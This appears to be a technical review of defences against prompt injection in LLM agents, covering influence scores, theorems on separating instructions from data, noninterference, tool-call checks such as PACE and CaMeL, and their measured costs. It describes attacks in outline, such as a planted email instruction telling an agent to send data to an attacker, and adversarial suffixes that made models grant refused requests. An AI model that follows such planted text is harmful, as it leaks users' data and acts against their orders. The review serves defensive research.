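In this case the largest flow is the attack. But the agent's recommendation should depend heavily on an ordinary CV from a suitable applicant, which is just as untrusted. The amount on an invoice should also strongly affect whether the assistant pays. Štorek and colleagues accept that their score doesn't show whether an influence is harmful. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) addresses the same difficulty, that signals of causal influence can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

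They therefore use the score to find the relevant text and leave the decision to a second language model. This judge receives the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three most influential spans. On two benchmarks, the small model Qwen3-8B given three spans matched GPT-5.5 given the whole record, at less than an eightieth of the cost. The judge's input still includes the attacker's words, so the judge can't guarantee robust endorsement.

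The score can also reveal influence that a benchmark misses. In one test, a planted instruction told an agent to send the text of a particular email to an attacker. The agent wrote to the attacker's address but sent some calendar details instead, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. By the score's measure, 31% of the information in the recipient's address came from the planted text.

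### Tests on six models

Štorek and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM tests whether browser agents leak private data. The researchers ranked the input tokens by their influence on each action, counted how many of the top 50 came from the planted instruction or the private data, and used this count as the score. The table gives the probability, averaged over the six models, that a randomly chosen run in which the agent broke the rules scores higher than a randomly chosen run in which it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

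| Benchmark | Geometric Information Flow | Simple gradient | Attention (RTBAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The method clearly beats attention, but it is barely better than a simple gradient, which measures only the effect on the token the model wrote and has no theorem behind it. Štorek and colleagues describe its recall as near-perfect, which seems generous for private data. The test also assumes that someone already knows which tokens an attacker planted. When asked to pick out the influential tokens, GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse on average and cost about nine times as much.

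The method needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-5.5. To test whether another model's internals could be used instead, the researchers used Qwen3-0.6B to analyse AgentDojo runs by Qwen3-32B and by GPT-OSS-120B, which is 200 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B. Using the small model instead of the original changed the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.7 percentage points. This suggests that quite different models respond to the same suspicious phrases, at least on this benchmark.

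### What the theorem about flow covers

Let $U$ be the random change to the span and $Y$ the token that the real model draws. The main theorem, which Štorek and colleagues checked in Lean, is

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF} + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0.$$

The error term $o(\tau)$ shrinks faster than $\tau$, so the Gaussian channel does not understate the flow through the real model for vanishingly small changes. The proof assumes that the network responds almost linearly near the original input, and it gives no bound for changes of any particular size.

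An attacker who replaces one word with another moves its embedding a fixed distance, not a vanishingly small one, and rewriting an email moves many embeddings at once. Suppose the assistant that abandons its goal when an email contains a special code receives the code with one digit wrong. Tiny changes to that digit's embedding may do nothing, leaving the score close to zero, but correcting the digit would make the assistant abandon its goal. Noninterference covers every pair of possible emails, so a low score can't establish it.

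The theorem doesn't directly cover the figures the system reports, either. An exact calculation would take thousands of passes through the network for each output token, so the system estimates a simpler quantity, the sum of the squared gains in all directions, by sending a few random probes through the network. This sum gives an upper bound on the flow, but the bound is loose when gains are large. In the example with a gain of 3, it is about 6.5 bits instead of 1.66. In a check on 150 tokens, even the estimate with the fewest probes ranked the input tokens almost exactly as the full calculation did. Its scores had a relative error of 63%, which fell only to 36% with 64 times as many probes, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the number of bits. No theorem covers the use of a small model to analyse a large one.

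### Whether training can guarantee separation

Measurement can't provide a guarantee, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that training can't either. Their theorem covers models that embed trusted and untrusted tokens in the same way, so that "pay" begins as the same list of numbers whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

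The property they want is called Semantic-Faithful Control. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions, $u$ and $u'$ two untrusted texts, and $C(s,u)$ the probabilities of the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Then

$$u \equiv u' \implies C(s,u) = C(s,u')$$

where $u \equiv u'$ means that the two texts have the same meaning for the task. This is abstract noninterference with meaning as the property allowed to have an influence. A model violates it by refusing a harmful request in plain English but granting the same request in a different encoding. Pant and colleagues cite a real violation that Zou and others published in 2023, in which adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens made models grant requests they had refused.

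The theorem has three assumptions:

- Untrusted text enters the computation that produces the control decisions. Attention lets this happen in any ordinary model that can use the text.
- The model can tell who wrote something only from internal representations in which trusted and untrusted text overlap. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $D$, even the best guess is wrong with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1-D)$. With a distance of 0.8, that is 10%.
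- There are endlessly many ways to express the same meaning, and only a finite amount of training makes the model treat them alike.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee the property for all inputs. Their argument shows that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't prove good behaviour on every other text. But their proof ends with the stronger claim that the model must fail on some text outside its training, which doesn't follow. Suppose a model's attention takes in the email, but its later layers don't use it when choosing a tool. This model meets all three assumptions and satisfies the property. Establishing that a particular model works this way would take a proof about its weights rather than more training examples.

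The experiment by Pant and colleagues is consistent with this weaker reading. They tried five kinds of prompt injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies, but the researchers accept that this is not a violation of their property in the strict sense.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out goal stability. A model could keep its goal whatever it reads, even though no one could prove this from its training record. The property is also a poor stand-in for goal stability, because an assistant that forwards invoices whenever anyone asks, in any language or encoding, satisfies it. Emails A and C have different meanings, so the property doesn't compare them.

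Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from the theorem, such as models with separate networks for trusted and untrusted text, and agents in which an outside program authorises tool calls. They also exclude ASIDE, a model design that gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer on. ASIDE gives the model a mark of origin that an attacker can't forge, but the model still has to learn how to use it. Pant and colleagues make a similar objection to position markers, arguing that even perfectly identifying untrusted text doesn't stop it from influencing a decision.

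Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state a related theorem in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. If a system identifies commands only by the content of a single token stream, some attacker's text will pass as a command "with non-zero probability". This is a very weak statement about a model that draws tokens at random, because such a model gives every token some probability. An assistant with an empty inbox therefore also has a non-zero probability of forwarding invoices. Noninterference requires only that emails don't change that probability.

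### Noninterference as a yardstick

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines every tool call just before it runs. Although the checks are outside the model, the paper calls noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim".

Their yardstick is a probabilistic version for secrets. Let $E_{c,s}$ be the distribution of everything the agent sends out in context $c$ when the secret is $s$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two distributions. Noninterference up to a tolerance $\delta$ requires

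$$d\left(E_{c,s_0}, E_{c,s_1}\right) \le \delta$$

for every context and every pair of secrets. An attacker can write part of the context, so nobody can list all the cases, and a finite number of runs can't settle a claim about distributions.

PACE makes two checks on each call. The first uses a record of where data came from to find and cut any route by which secrets or untrusted text could reach an unsafe effect. The second determines whether the user's request authorises the effect. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that the first check cuts every *recorded* route and that the second approves only authorised effects, provided the tool descriptions are accurate. This result falls short of noninterference for two main reasons.

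The record is incomplete. PACE can detect a secret in several standard encodings, but not after a model has paraphrased or translated it. The search for routes also leaves out influence on the agent's choice of action, so it can miss implicit flows.

Refusals can also leak information, just as an LLMbda program can by failing to finish. If PACE blocks a reply because it contains a secret, an attacker may still learn something from getting no reply. Li, Wang and colleagues do not prove a bound on such leaks.

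There is also a gap between the version with the proofs and the version in the experiments. The tested version can restore a call that the first check has blocked if the second approves it, and the restored call may no longer have its routes cut. An experiment with a Qwen model on selected cases suggests why they allowed this:

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
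|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Routes only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full tested system | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The check on routes is the closest to noninterference, but by itself it made the agent nearly useless. Most of the security in the usable system comes from the check on authority, which is based on what the user permitted rather than on whether a stranger had any influence.

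### Certifying a program in advance

PACE has to examine every call again. Li, Wang and colleagues describe an obstacle to the more convenient approach of inspecting an agent's components once and then trusting them. Two add-ons for sending email can have identical code and differ only in the written instructions that tell the model what to put in the message. One set specifies a fixed template, and the other tells the model to copy in a password. If a reviewer's evidence doesn't distinguish between the two add-ons, the reviewer can't safely exempt either from later checks.

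A November result applies even to a reviewer who can read everything and take unlimited time. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who judges programs written by an AI. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
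|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output for both values of a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

An example for the first requirement is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture. More generally, a program can run any computation and perform the forbidden action if the computation finishes. Certifying every safe program of this kind would solve the halting problem, the obstacle Denning and Denning met in 1977.

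The second requirement, a form of noninterference, is harder than the first because certificates can't cover every leak either. Suppose a program publishes 0 if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs a long computation and publishes 0 only if the computation finishes. The program leaks the secret if the computation never finishes, but no finite observation can establish that it never will.

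This part of the result depends on the definition, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. Under Askarov and colleagues' definition, one run may stop producing output before the other, so this program is secure. Any violation then eventually produces two outputs that disagree, so certificates could cover all violations, but still not all secure programs.

The theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, with no limit on running time. It is less relevant to a single response from a language model, because the model reads a bounded text and stops at a fixed maximum length, and the difficulty is instead the enormous number of possible inputs. The theorem is more relevant to the program around the model and to code that the model writes.

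The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular agent is impossible to certify. A planner that never receives the email is easy to certify. A gatekeeper can keep a checkable list that contains only safe programs and accept that some safe ones are missing, as the Linux kernel does when it verifies small extension programs. These omissions are unavoidable because, for any sound set of rules, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own certificate and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Sound rules can't certify this program, so it never performs the action and is safe.

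A time limit makes every such question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But no shortcut works for every program, because a program can compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore sometimes run for about as long as the program's time limit.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones, leaving aside programs whose status was unclear. But an attacker can delay the forbidden action beyond any fixed number of steps.

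### Boundaries outside the model

A check that blocks forbidden actions when an agent attempts them can work without predicting anything. Bhattarai and Vu argue that agents with access to private data and powerful tools need this kind of check. In their design, the model can only propose actions from a fixed list, and an ordinary program allows or denies each one according to rules about the user, the labels and the tool. They prove that no output from the model can cause an action that the program denies.

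The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the design, provided that every action goes through the program and the program works correctly. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the inseparability theorem doesn't undermine it. But it guarantees less than noninterference does. Suppose the rules let the assistant pay any known supplier up to 500 euros. An email could then cause a payment that the rules allow but nobody ordered. Bhattarai and Vu also say that the model may still suggest unsafe actions, as it may in FIDES.

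*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to noninterference by protecting particular parts of each action. An agent may read and quote untrusted text, but that text has no authority over fields such as the choice of tool, the recipient or whether the user has approved. The protection relies on trustworthy tools and a correct record of approvals, and it doesn't prevent the text from influencing a person who reads it.

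Bhattarai and Vu admit that strict boundaries will sometimes block legitimate actions and that good rules are hard to write. They propose that a gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of actions and reduce task success by less than 10%, but they report no measurements. Other researchers have measured the cost. *CapLite* (2026) compares several defences for agents that run on small models:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens used, relative to CapLite |
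|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | About 29% | 0 | 1 |
| CaMeL | About the same | 20 | 5.5 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 1.6 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 3.5 |
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 3.7 |

CaMeL failed in 20 of 13,935 attempts, or 0.14%. But when Li, Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 28% of the time with a DeepSeek model and 36% with a GPT model. The attacks and models were different, and a defence may also become weaker when other researchers adapt it to their own tests. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, ranks CaMeL as the most effective defence overall. Rewording an injection doesn't get past CaMeL's flow tracking if the policies are correct. But CaMeL caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models, even when there was no attack.

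The extra model calls also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies information-flow control to browser agents, reports an average cost per task of $0.37 to $1.42 depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. Developers also have more to prepare. An ordinary agent can call a tool and see what comes back, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle the result before it exists. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, the researchers had to describe every tool's output format exactly before the agents could complete a reasonable share of their tasks.
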